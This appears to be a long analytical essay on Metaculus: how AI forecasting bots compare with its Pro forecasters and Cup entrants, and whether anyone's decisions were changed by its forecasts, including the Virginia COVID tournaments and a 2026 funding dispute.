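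Metaculus reported the bots' worst result against the Pros for the second quarter of 2025. The two teams were next compared in spring 2026, and by then the bot team had gained almost 19 points. That gain is about four times the standard error of the change, so luck is a poor explanation. It is unclear when the gap closed, because the bots had no contest with the Pros in between.

### Neither a lead nor a tie

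The Pros led by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, which is like the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 80.2% and giving it 80%. The p-value means that two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart 93.5% of the time, so the result isn't evidence that the Pros are better.

The result also doesn't show that the teams are equal. The interval runs from a Pro lead of more than 6 points to a bot lead of about the same size, and a lead that large in either direction would matter to someone choosing between the teams. The p-value of 0.935 doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equal. The summer score was closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval was wider. Wilson found no clear change between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

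To claim equality, Metaculus would have to decide how small a gap to treat as equal. If the limit is 5 points, only the spring interval fits within it, and only just. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of about −1.0 and an interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. This is fairly good evidence that the teams are close, although the combined score averages over two different teams of bots.

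Finding out who is slightly ahead would take far more questions. In spring the score had a standard deviation of about 18 points from one question to the next. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one point at the usual 5% level, Metaculus would need about

(2.8 × 18 / 1)² ≈ 2,500

shared questions. At around 100 per season, that would take 25 seasons, and the bots would have changed beyond recognition by then.

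The spring average doesn't show that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but that when the bots won, they often won by more. If the two teams had been equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would happen about one time in a hundred. The Pros were therefore usually a little more accurate and sometimes much less accurate, so the choice between the teams depends partly on how much harm the rare big mistakes would do.

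Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In a combined ranking, Pros took all the top ten places in early 2025, nine in spring 2026 and six in summer 2026, including the top four. These rankings are noisier than the team comparison, because with hundreds of bots a few will do well by luck. They also add up points, which penalizes bots that leave questions unanswered. In spring 2026, the bot Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the ten Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th.

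### What made the bots better

Metaculus tests language models by running dozens of its own bots with the same short prompt. In the prompt, Metaculus tells the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. It also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly. Most of these bots search the news, run the prompt five times and combine the answers.

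In spring 2026 the bot using GPT-5.1 came first among these bots, but its lead over the next few models was within the margin of error. More reasoning had a clearer effect. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher level of reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level, which would happen by luck once in 256 tries. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at the higher level and 4.6 at the standard one.

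Developers also improve bots through scaffolding, the software around the model that searches for evidence, divides up the work and combines the results. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several kinds of research at once, takes screenshots of the web pages used to resolve a question, and combines the results of multiple runs. It's unclear which of these helped.

Metaculus's *FutureEval* puts the benefit of good scaffolding, the code and prompts built around a model, at around nine months of progress in the models themselves. In early 2025, a Metaculus bot with a simple prompt and OpenAI's o1 model beat every outside developer. After nine months of work, one developer realized that a single line of code calling the best model did better, and quit. Over the next three tournaments, however, the best bot with a simple prompt placed 2nd out of 96, 14th out of 134 and 18th out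 of 173. After surveying 39 developers about the autumn 2025 season, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses the leading models.

The spring ranking probably exaggerates the benefit of scaffolding. Metaculus left its own bots unchanged all season, while outside developers could switch to newer models. Nine of the ten best outside bots in its survey used GPT-5.4, while the best simple bot used GPT-5.1. In a cleaner comparison from early 2025, two bots both used GPT-4o. The one with elaborate scaffolding, twsummerbot, averaged 5.5 points, and the simple one averaged −5.5.

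Averaging bots' forecasts helps up to a point. Against the Pro team in spring, the best single bot scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Combining forecasts cancels errors only if the errors differ, so adding a hundred weak bots, many of which run on the same few models, mostly repeats the same mistakes.

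The evidence on smaller design choices is weak. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares survey answers with scores for 48 bots from the spring season. None of the correlations stayed significant after Metaculus corrected for running 33 tests. The strongest, 0.42, was between a bot's score and its use of GPT-5.4 in the final forecast. In an earlier season, prize winners used an average of about 1.7 research sources, compared with one for other developers, but developers who add a second source probably also take more care, which can affect winnings. One developer lost about $500 in prize money to a single bug.

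### The Metaculus Cups

Bots have had more striking success in the Metaculus Cup (formerly the Quarterly Cup), the site's most popular contest for people. Entrants forecast around 50 questions on current events each season. According to Metaculus (2026), bots can enter but can't win the prizes.

In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus's o1 bot came 25th out of 617. That summer, a bot from the startup Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a news report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and a bot from Preseen, another startup, came third (Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

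Bots did better still in the summer 2026 Cup. On August 20, while the Cup was still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Two people followed with 621 and 588 points, ahead of the bots cassi and manticAI with 557 and 533. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans in the Cup, citing a September 16 report in The Economist.

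De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so might be expected to promote such successes, described the Cup results as more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions. The August standings support that caution. In FutureEval's spring season, a typical Pro's score varied by about 32 points from question to question. If Cup scores vary as much, luck alone would typically move a total over 50 questions by about 225 points, more than the 128 points that separated first place from fifth. Averaging over each question's lifetime probably makes Cup scores steadier, but not enough for the order of the top five to mean much.

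### Why bots could lead the Cup without beating the Pros

The humans in the Cup are much weaker forecasters on average than the Pro team. Ben Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons, pointed out after the summer 2025 Cup that most entrants were amateurs. Many people also forecast only a few questions, while a bot can answer all of them. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

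The best Cup entrants are excellent forecasters, but each competes alone. In FutureEval, the bots have to beat the median forecast of ten Pros who can discuss every question, which removes many individual errors. So a bot can outscore nearly every person in a contest and still lose to a team. The startup bots that did well in the Cup weren't obviously better than the Pros in FutureEval. In the spring season, manticAI came 19th in the combined ranking, below all ten Pros, and laertes wasn't in the top 20. Both may have improved by the summer.

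The two contests also reward different work. A FutureEval bot makes its forecast in one 90-minute window and doesn't need to update it. In the Cup, entrants gain by revising their forecasts whenever there is news, and bots can keep checking for it without tiring. De Neufville describes Preseen's bot reading election results in Amharic for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another. Few people would do this for a share of $5,000. The startups can't win that money, but a high place in a well-known contest is good advertising.

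Cup forecasters, human or bot, can also adjust towards the Community Prediction once it is visible. FutureEval hides the Pros' forecasts, so it is the better test of what bots can do without copying their opponents.

### Bots against the Community Prediction

For most Metaculus users, the useful comparison is between bots and the Community Prediction. Wilson and Bash compared a team of bots with Cup participants on 27 questions in early 2025, using forecasts from just before the Community Prediction became visible. The participants won by 4.8 points, but with so few questions this is only weak evidence that they forecast better than the bots.

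By June 2026 the Community Prediction was only slightly ahead of the best of Metaculus's simple bots. On a scale where GPT-4o scores zero, the Pros had 36.0 points, the Community Prediction had 22.4 and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had 19.5. Those bots lack good scaffolding, so the best outside bots may already be ahead of the Community Prediction. Bots' near-parity with the Pros in FutureEval also suggests this, because the Pros are well ahead of the Community Prediction.

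A bot that forecasts as accurately as a human crowd may still be relying on a crowd's forecasts. Mantic told Metaculus in 2025 that its system used outside forecasts as a data source, along with news and economic data. The problem is easiest to see on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's contest between AI and human forecasters, which gives AI systems the current market price on some questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that nobody has examined whether the top systems there forecast independently or just repackage market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but an August 2026 analysis, *The copier line*, gives its objection some support. It found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it.

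### Cheap forecasts on a human platform

Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. In autumn 2025, the developers of FutureEval's more successful bots reported spending about $1.40 per question. At that price, forecasts on all 297 questions of the spring season would have cost a little over $400. Bots also make it easier to keep forecasts updated. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs a forecasting initiative at the research organization RAND, said that people would need months just to make initial forecasts on all the questions it follows.

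This weakens Metaculus's oldest advantage. A reader can find an event's probability on the site only if somebody has posted the question and enough people have answered it, whereas a bot will answer any question on request and explain its reasoning. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already presents probabilities from experts and Metaculus alongside those of three competing AI companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and includes the companies' written reasoning.

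Metaculus could lose forecasters as well as readers. People who forecast because they like being right may enjoy it less if they keep losing to software, and those who stay will increasingly use AI. If many of them consult the same few models, the crowd will contain less independent information, even if each person becomes more accurate. Excluding bots from the Community Prediction doesn't stop people from submitting forecasts they copied from bots.

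Anyone can now generate a probability cheaply, which makes other parts of Metaculus's work more valuable. To judge a forecast's quality, a buyer needs new questions with clear criteria, an impartial ruling on each outcome, and a strong human record for comparison. Metaculus produces all three. FutureEval is in effect a business that tests forecasters, and it depends more on question writers and ten good Pros than on a large crowd.

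There are also forecasts for which nobody has shown that bots can replace people. FutureEval's questions resolve within months, so its results are weak evidence of how well bots would predict the arrival of general AI. Alexander says that conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, still need testing. People have no proven record on many of these questions either, so the main reason to keep a human crowd forecasting them is that its forecasts might differ from the bots' in useful ways.

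Metaculus still promotes forecasting as a contest among people. In the Cup that runs until January 1, 2027, the community competes against a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, and Metaculus will add $2,500 to the prizes if the Community Prediction beats him.

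## Who used the forecasts, and for what

People outside Metaculus have used its forecasts in four ways: they have quoted them, used them in their own calculations, studied the questions and outcomes as research data, and changed decisions because of them. Open Philanthropy funded the platform mainly in the hope that its forecasts would change decisions. This use is also the hardest to document, because people rarely record that a forecast changed their minds.

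### Quoted forecasts

Most documented quotations of the forecasts cite the dates for general AI. When the median forecast for weak AGI reached 2026 in the spring of 2023, the news site The Decoder reported it under a headline about "human-like AI". Our World in Data republished the question's wording.

In the clearest government example, the UK's Government Office for Science cited Metaculus in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, an October 2023 paper on the most capable AI models. The office, which had consulted more than 50 experts, reported that surveys gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by dates between 2040 and 2068. It added, "Some public surveys and prediction platforms expect AGI much sooner". The footnote for the prediction platforms cites Metaculus's weak AGI question.

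That question is a poor match for the surveys, because a system could meet its four conditions without being near human level. Metaculus's general AI question would have been a closer match, and its median in the spring of 2023 was almost six years later than the cited question's. The sentence is still correct, since both medians were well before 2040, but a reader who follows the footnote will see a bigger disagreement than there was.

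The paper also relied little on the forecast, and a different date on Metaculus would hardly have changed it. The office called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often under- or overestimates technological progress and can draw on too narrow a range of expertise. It doubted that a focus on AGI was productive, because a system's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it. To help officials plan, it wrote five scenarios for 2030 and recommended proposals that would hold up under uncertainty. The paper was not a statement of government policy.

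Later reports for policymakers discuss forecasting more, though not Metaculus in particular. The foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, credits the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute with the research behind the report's scenarios and forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) has a section on crowd forecasting and prediction markets, as well as sections on expert surveys, computing power and extrapolated trends. Its summary cites only one work, a survey of AI researchers.

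The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute gave a likely reason in a reply to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He wrote that typical platforms don't collect forecasts from the kinds of experts policymakers rely on, so government reports can't easily cite them. He has an interest in this argument because his organization does collect such forecasts, but the concern about narrow expertise in the UK paper supports it. An official can defend a forecast from named economists more easily than one from anonymous users, even if the users have been more accurate.

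Vox's journalists supplied their own forecasts rather than using Metaculus's. Each year, the writers of its Future Perfect section make predictions for the coming year. For 2025, Metaculus hosted their questions so that readers could forecast alongside them, with $2,500 in prizes. This is a good use of the site because it lets readers compare the journalists' forecasts with a crowd's.

### Forecasts inside other people's analyses

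*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a Metaculus forecast as an input to an economic model, so a different forecast would change its results. The model describes how people would save and lend if they expected AI to transform the economy. In the model, households with more wealth may get control of more AI labor when transformative AI arrives, and this expectation affects how much they save today. The model uses a probability of arrival for every year. The paper runs it once with Ajeya Cotra's estimates and once with a distribution from Metaculus, and reports interest rates, returns on capital and savings rates for each.

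The calculation uses the whole forecast, not just the median. The model follows the economy for as long as transformative AI has not arrived, so the number that matters in any year is the chance of arrival in that year, given that it hasn't happened yet:

h(t) = (F(t+1) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

F(t) is the forecast probability of arrival by the start of year t. For example, Metaculus's general AI forecast of February 2025 put a quarter of its probability before October 2026, another quarter between then and April 2030, and a third quarter between then and April 2038. If the yearly chance is constant within each period, it is about 16% in the first, 11% in the second and 8% in the third. The median alone, April 2030, doesn't show that the crowd gave the first two years the highest yearly chance of arrival.

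Running the model on two forecasts is good practice, since a reader who distrusts the Metaculus crowd can see what changes with Cotra's numbers. The weak point is that the model and the Metaculus forecast may describe different events. In the model, the economy grows by 30% a year after transformative AI arrives, and interest rates settle at about 35%. Neither of Metaculus's general AI questions requires any effect on growth. A system could assemble the model car and pass the two-hour Turing test while the economy grew at 3%. If the paper's curve came from one of these questions, the paper uses the timing of one event for a different and probably later one, and the model's interest rates would react too early.

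Metaculus has also produced its own policy analyses. In 2023 it held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, soon after the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Pro Forecasters and subject experts from several organizations combined forecasts with scenario planning to assess ways of reducing AI risk, and Metaculus published the conclusions. The workshop is an example of AI forecasts being used in policy analysis, but it isn't evidence of outside demand for them, because Anthony Aguirre co-founded both Metaculus and the institute.

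A policy analysis of this kind often needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an accident if a law passes and if it doesn't. Gaia Dempsey, then Metaculus's chief executive, said in FAS's *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey* that such forecasts would make the relative value of different policies "unmistakably clear".

Comparing forecasts made with and without a law may not show the law's effect, because governments don't pass laws at random. Suppose a country will probably license AI developers only if there has already been a serious accident. Forecasters might then reasonably give a 30% chance of a later accident if the law passes and 10% if it doesn't. A minister who took the difference as the law's effect would conclude that licensing triples the risk, even though the forecasters may all think it reduces the risk. The forecasts are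 a guide to the effect only if the question also fixes the circumstances in which the law passes.

Metaculus ran a tournament with the AI Index in 2018–2019, and its organizers chose the questions with policymakers in mind. In *Measurement in AI Policy*, Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus presented such forecasts as a guide for strategic decisions about AI. But the choice of questions doesn't show that policymakers used the forecasts.

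### Questions as research data

Researchers can use Metaculus more easily than policymakers can, because they mostly need its questions and outcomes, which are useful whether or not the crowd's forecasts were right. Studies of forecasting methods have used hundreds or thousands of resolved questions. Janna Lu, an economist at George Mason University, tested language models on 464 of them in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), using tournament data that Metaculus shared.

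Lu tested 12 models on 334 questions from July to September 2024 and another 130 from the following two months. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. The questions covered subjects including politics, economics, health, sports and films, and the answer came an average of 38 days after the forecast. For each question, Lu gave each model summaries of recent news articles and asked for a probability five times.

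News searches can leak the answer if they return a later article. Lu collected the articles for the main set afterwards, filtering them by publication date, but collected those for the smaller set on the day each question opened. The models scored similarly on the two sets, so leaks probably didn't help them much.

Lu concluded in the abstract that the best models did better than the human crowd but "still significantly underperform a group of experts". The experts were ten forecasters Metaculus had hired, and they answered only some of the questions. All the scores below are Brier scores, so lower is better.

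| Forecaster | Questions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, main set | 334 | 0.135 | not given |
| Experts, main set | 157 | 0.157 | 0.0225 |
| OpenAI's o3-pro, smaller set | 130 | 0.131 | not given |
| Experts, smaller set | 41 | 0.122 | 0.0196 |

The claim about experts rests on comparing the experts' median score, 0.0225, with the model's mean, 0.135. A median and a mean can be very different, even for the same forecaster. Someone who always gives 85% to one outcome, and is right four times in five, has a median Brier score of 0.0225 and a mean of 0.16. Half of the experts' scores were 0.0225 or better, but a few bad misses raised their mean without affecting the median.

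In the main set, o3's mean score was slightly better than the experts', by about one standard error. In the smaller set, the experts' mean score was better than o3-pro's by about a quarter of a standard error. These comparisons are only approximate, because the models also answered many questions that the experts didn't. The study therefore doesn't show whether the experts were better or worse than the best models. In Metaculus's own comparison for the summer of 2024, its Pros did better than the bots, but those bots used models available that year, and o3 came out in 2025.

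The claim about the crowd is also weak. Lu compared o3's 0.135 with crowd scores of 0.149 and 0.121 from two earlier studies that used other questions, and acknowledged that scores on different question sets aren't directly comparable. The Community Prediction on the same 464 questions would have been the natural benchmark. Lu also fitted a straight line to the models' scores and projected that they would match top forecasters before May 2027, but the projection means little if the target on the chart is a median and the models' scores are means.

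The most reliable result is the comparison between two ways of asking, because both used the same questions and the same news. Lu asked the models for forecasts directly, and also asked them to write a scene, set on the day the answer was known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened. Some earlier work had suggested that fiction draws out knowledge that a direct question doesn't. In Lu's test, writing the scene made 11 of the 12 models less accurate on the main set, and o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

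Political scientists at Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, used the site for their July 2026 comparison with experts and AI companies. The experts answered only six of the questions. One company's forecasts dated from June 16, while the experts could answer until July 27, so some forecasters had almost six more weeks of news than others. Even so, such a comparison is hard to do without a public site that states each question precisely and records when and how it resolved.

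This is the best-documented use of Metaculus and a fairly strong reason to keep a site like it running, but we can learn little from it about the AI forecasts. Lu's questions were about debates, inflation and flu, and a study of language models would have worked equally well without any Metaculus forecasts about AI.

### Looking for a changed decision

Virginia is the best place to look for a decision that used Metaculus's forecasts, because a public agency there worked with Metaculus for years and both sides wrote about it. These forecasts were about public health, not AI. In April 2021 the state's health department and Metaculus launched a COVID-19 tournament called Keep Virginia Safe. By August over 100 people had made more than 4,000 forecasts, and the Virginia Department of Health (2021) said in a press release that community forecasting had "informed" the state's modeling and planning.

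In *Announcing Keep Virginia Safe II* (2023), Metaculus said that the first Keep Virginia Safe tournament, which ended with nearly 15,000 forecasts, helped with "design and resource planning" for vaccination, testing and contact tracing. When it announced the winners, Metaculus said that the Virginia Department of Health had used the predictions in planning sessions and shared them with local staff, epidemiologists and the governor's office.

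These statements show that officials saw the forecasts, but none mentions a plan that officials then changed. Metaculus' *Keep Virginia Safe II Update* (2023) comes closest. Forecasters thought a second flu peak unlikely that season, and the update says that officials "can allocate those resources more effectively", but not whether they did. It also says that a forecast of when the government would stop buying COVID-19 vaccines helped staff to prepare.

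The Virginia Department of Health's page *Foresight & Analytics*, last updated in June 2024, describes the department's work with the University of Virginia and Metaculus. It says that the university's models were "instrumental in the decision to pause alternative care facilities" early in the pandemic, and that the pause saved a lot of money and staff time. For Metaculus, the page lists the tournaments and their subjects but mentions no decision that they informed.

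The comparison is a little unfair to Metaculus. The state paused the facilities when officials knew very little and any good estimate was valuable, before it began working with Metaculus. Two of the Metaculus tournaments also supplied forecasts to the university's models, so some of the benefit may be included in the models' results. Still, the department was clearly willing to credit a partner with a specific decision, and after three years of work with Metaculus it apparently had none that it wanted to credit to the forecasts.

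Other claims have the same gap. FAS, which was about to run a tournament with Metaculus, wrote in the introduction to its interview with Dempsey that the company had helped state governments make better decisions on COVID-19, but didn't give an example. Metaculus says that its Pros quickly updated their forecasts for the CDC as avian flu and measles spread, but that describes the delivery of the forecasts rather than their use.

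Open Philanthropy would be the best source on how the AI forecasts were used, since it paid for them partly to help its own planning. In its grant descriptions, it wrote about decisions it hoped Metaculus would improve but didn't name any that Metaculus had improved. One of its staff, Javier Prieto, studied the AI forecasts closely, but to check their accuracy. Metaculus influenced a funder's choices most directly through its benchmark for bots, which Coefficient Giving used as the standard for judging proposals for new accuracy tests.

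### The dispute over value

In spring 2026, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that the effective altruism movement had put nearly $100 million into forecasting, with almost nothing to show for it. He named Metaculus as a main recipient. He said other causes could point to hens out of cages, lives saved from malaria, or AI laws passed or nearly passed. He knew of no case in which a forecast had led to "demonstrably better decisions" about something people ultimately care about. He thought forecasting survived because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

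Several people who work in forecasting partly agreed. One, a forecaster for the Swift Centre consultancy, wrote that he liked Metaculus but that it had absorbed a lot of money in five years and "not clearly changed much". He would have preferred to fund smaller and stranger projects. Two years earlier, the organizer of the AI forecasting surveys that Metaculus copied had guessed that Metaculus's AI tournament had significantly improved almost no important decisions.

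*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* is a first-hand explanation by the head of the Swift Centre, a former UK Treasury adviser. He asked dozens of policy officials about the reports and platforms that funders had paid for, and most laughed and said they had no time to read them. Some asked what the platforms were. In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so a precise answer to somebody else's question is little help. Even if an analyst puts a percentage in a memo to a minister, the minister's office may send it back as too technical.

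His evidence is anecdotal, and he has an interest in the conclusion because the Swift Centre sells workshops and advice. He complains that funders paid for platforms when they could have paid for work like his. But his account fits the Virginia record, and he knows how a British ministry works better than most forecasters do. He also thinks forecasting is useful mainly when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 points apart and have to explain why. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which also makes forecasting grants, said something similar in the replies to Abramovitch. People the staff member had interviewed about a grant to a think tank saw good forecasts as almost a side effect of writing questions and bringing out disagreements.

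If they are right, a public website like Metaculus is poorly placed to deliver most of the benefit, because volunteers argue about the question and the official who has to decide sees a median at the end.

Another commenter had written Metaculus questions because he wanted the answers, but usually learned little because too few people forecast on them. Only 19 people had forecast on the question about Parliament, which asks whether anyone there will mention "decision making under deep uncertainty" in connection with AI before 2031. They gave it a 49% chance, with the middle half of the forecasts between 18% and 53%.

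A researcher who works with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of experimental results, replied that even five forecasts bring much of the benefit of a crowd. The arithmetic supports her. If forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging five forecasts cuts the expected squared error by 48% compared with a single forecast. Averaging 19 cuts it by 57%, and adding more forecasters can never cut it by more than 60%. Prieto likewise saw no benefit from more forecasters in a tournament where every question had at least about 25.

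The number of forecasts is probably not the real problem. Her platform asks people who know the field, and another commenter noted that detailed technical questions on Metaculus don't get the same attention. Nineteen people who each spent two minutes on a question mostly lack the same knowledge. Paying five well-informed people to work on the question for a day would probably do more for the person who asked it than advertising it to another thousand users.

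### Testing the replies

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive gave the longest defense of forecasting. He compared his institute to Our World in Data, Epoch AI and policy think tanks, whose work helps many people a little but is hard to trace to results. Someone from the Swift Centre argued similarly that Metaculus is a public good that deserves some funding.

Anyone can read a Metaculus forecast without paying, so the company can't charge most of the people who benefit, and a market would provide too little forecasting. This is a sound argument that a useful site might need a subsidy, but it doesn't establish how useful the site is. In its reply, the Swift Centre put a reasonable subsidy for core platforms in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, while Open Philanthropy's platform grants to Metaculus had averaged $3.75 million each.

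Supporters can also fairly say that some forecasting was never meant to guide decisions directly. The organizer of the AI surveys wrote in a comment under the LessWrong copy of the post that he ran them to show people how fast AI was moving compared with their expectations, and to find out who predicts it well (*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*). He had seen others refer to an analysis of the results, which was some evidence that this worked. He thought that the overall impact was unclear and that running the 2026 survey, which took him 18 hours, was a borderline decision. Metaculus's AI questions can serve the same two purposes, but the platform grants cost much more than 18 hours of work, so the questions need to achieve much more to justify them.

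A second reply was that much of the influence is confidential. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but can't share the details. This is quite plausible, since companies rarely publish the advice they receive. Metaculus also runs private copies of its platform for clients, and may have examples it can't discuss.

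But an outsider can't give much weight to evidence that nobody will share. The claims are also about a different organization, which recruits experts and works directly with the people who will use its answers. And influence can do harm. Abramovitch thought that helping AI companies make decisions was probably bad for the world. A commenter who thinks superforecasters badly underrate the risk of extinction worried that their advice had made the companies' policies worse.

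The institute gave one public example that meets Abramovitch's standard better than anything from Metaculus. In a tournament on existential risk, its forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. Coefficient Giving later asked for proposals for better benchmarks, cited the tournament in its public explanation, and told the institute that the tournament had played a part. A reader can follow the steps from the forecast to a grantmaking decision. One or two examples like this would be enough to make a respectable case for Metaculus's AI forecasts.

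Others defended forecasting as a way to find talented people. Joel Becker, once a top trader on Manifold, went on to METR, and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*. Peter Wildeford, one of the Pros Metaculus features, co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Abramovitch suspected that able people simply do well at several things, and the order of events doesn't rule this out.

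A lawyer offered better evidence from his own career. He said he would never have worked with Epoch AI, where he co-wrote a report on how fast robot production could grow, if he hadn't been among the best forecasters on Metaculus. Abramovitch objected that this was just a forecasting record leading to a forecasting job. The lawyer answered that most of the report was research and data collection. His argument seems stronger, because Epoch AI found someone whose formal qualifications would never have brought him to its attention.

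One person's account can't show how often this happens, and a talent search doesn't need a permanent platform with thousands of questions. Bridgewater, for example, finds recruits through one yearly contest. But Metaculus's critics tend to leave out the recruitment benefit, and AI research organizations could easily measure it by asking new staff how they came to apply.

Abramovitch's own evidence is mostly that he looked for better decisions and didn't see any. This counts against forecasting only to the extent that he would have seen them. He wouldn't have seen the effects of private advice to an AI company, but he probably would have seen better decisions at a state agency that publishes accounts of its work, so the lack of reported improvements in Virginia is stronger evidence. His comparison with malaria nets also sets too high a standard for any kind of research. It would be fairer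 to compare Metaculus with other organizations that measure AI progress, but nobody in the dispute attempted that.

### Why citations can't settle it

Both sides would like a measure of the forecasts' usefulness that they can count. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive listed reports and newspapers that cite its work, and Metaculus could make a similar list. But a forecast is valuable when it changes what somebody does, and citations are weak evidence of that because people cite forecasts for many other reasons.

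Suppose that a funder can spend $3 million now to prepare for a new AI capability, which would otherwise do $10 million of damage if it arrives. She should prepare if the chance of its arriving is above 30%. The value to her of seeing a forecast first is

V = E[max(0, qB − C)] − max(0, pB − C)

B is the damage she can avoid by preparing, C is the cost of preparing, p is her current probability, and q is her probability after seeing the forecast. She starts at p = 40%, so she would prepare even without the forecast, and her expected gain is 0.4 × $10 million − $3 million = $1 million.

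If the crowd's forecast is equally likely to move her estimate to 60% or to 20%, she expects to gain an average of $1.5 million, which is $500,000 more than without the forecast. At 60% she prepares and expects to gain $3 million, and at 20% she doesn't prepare and spends nothing. But if the forecast could only move her estimate to 45% or 35%, she would prepare in both cases, and the forecast would be worth nothing to her. She might still cite it in her report to the board to support a decision she had already made.

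The UK government's footnote looks like a citation of that kind, since the paper's advice was to plan for several futures whatever the date of AGI. By contrast, a student who reads "AGI by 2033" and leaves medicine to work on AI safety has made a large decision because of a forecast, but will probably never cite it. 80,000 Hours bases some of its career advice on AI timelines, so there may be many such people, though they could have got their dates from expert surveys or long reports instead of Metaculus.

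A forecast can also have negative value if people trust it too much. If the true chance is 40% and a badly calibrated crowd forecast leads the funder to lower her estimate to 20%, she doesn't prepare and loses an expected $1 million. The forecast would still count as a success if judged by citations. So a widely quoted AGI date isn't necessarily useful, particularly if the people quoting it haven't read the question's resolution criteria.

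The example also shows why small gains in accuracy often don't matter. The Founders Pledge commenter knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. The funder only needs a forecast accurate enough to show whether the probability is above or below 30%. Metaculus has put a lot of effort into scoring rules and resolution criteria but, as far as its public record shows, less into finding people who are close to a threshold like hers.

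An experiment could directly measure how forecasts affect decisions, and the researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform said she was planning a randomized trial to do so. Metaculus could run a simpler version with its next government partner by asking officials to write down what they intend to do before and after they see the forecast. If it had done this in Virginia in 2021, it would now know whether the 15,000 forecasts changed any decisions.
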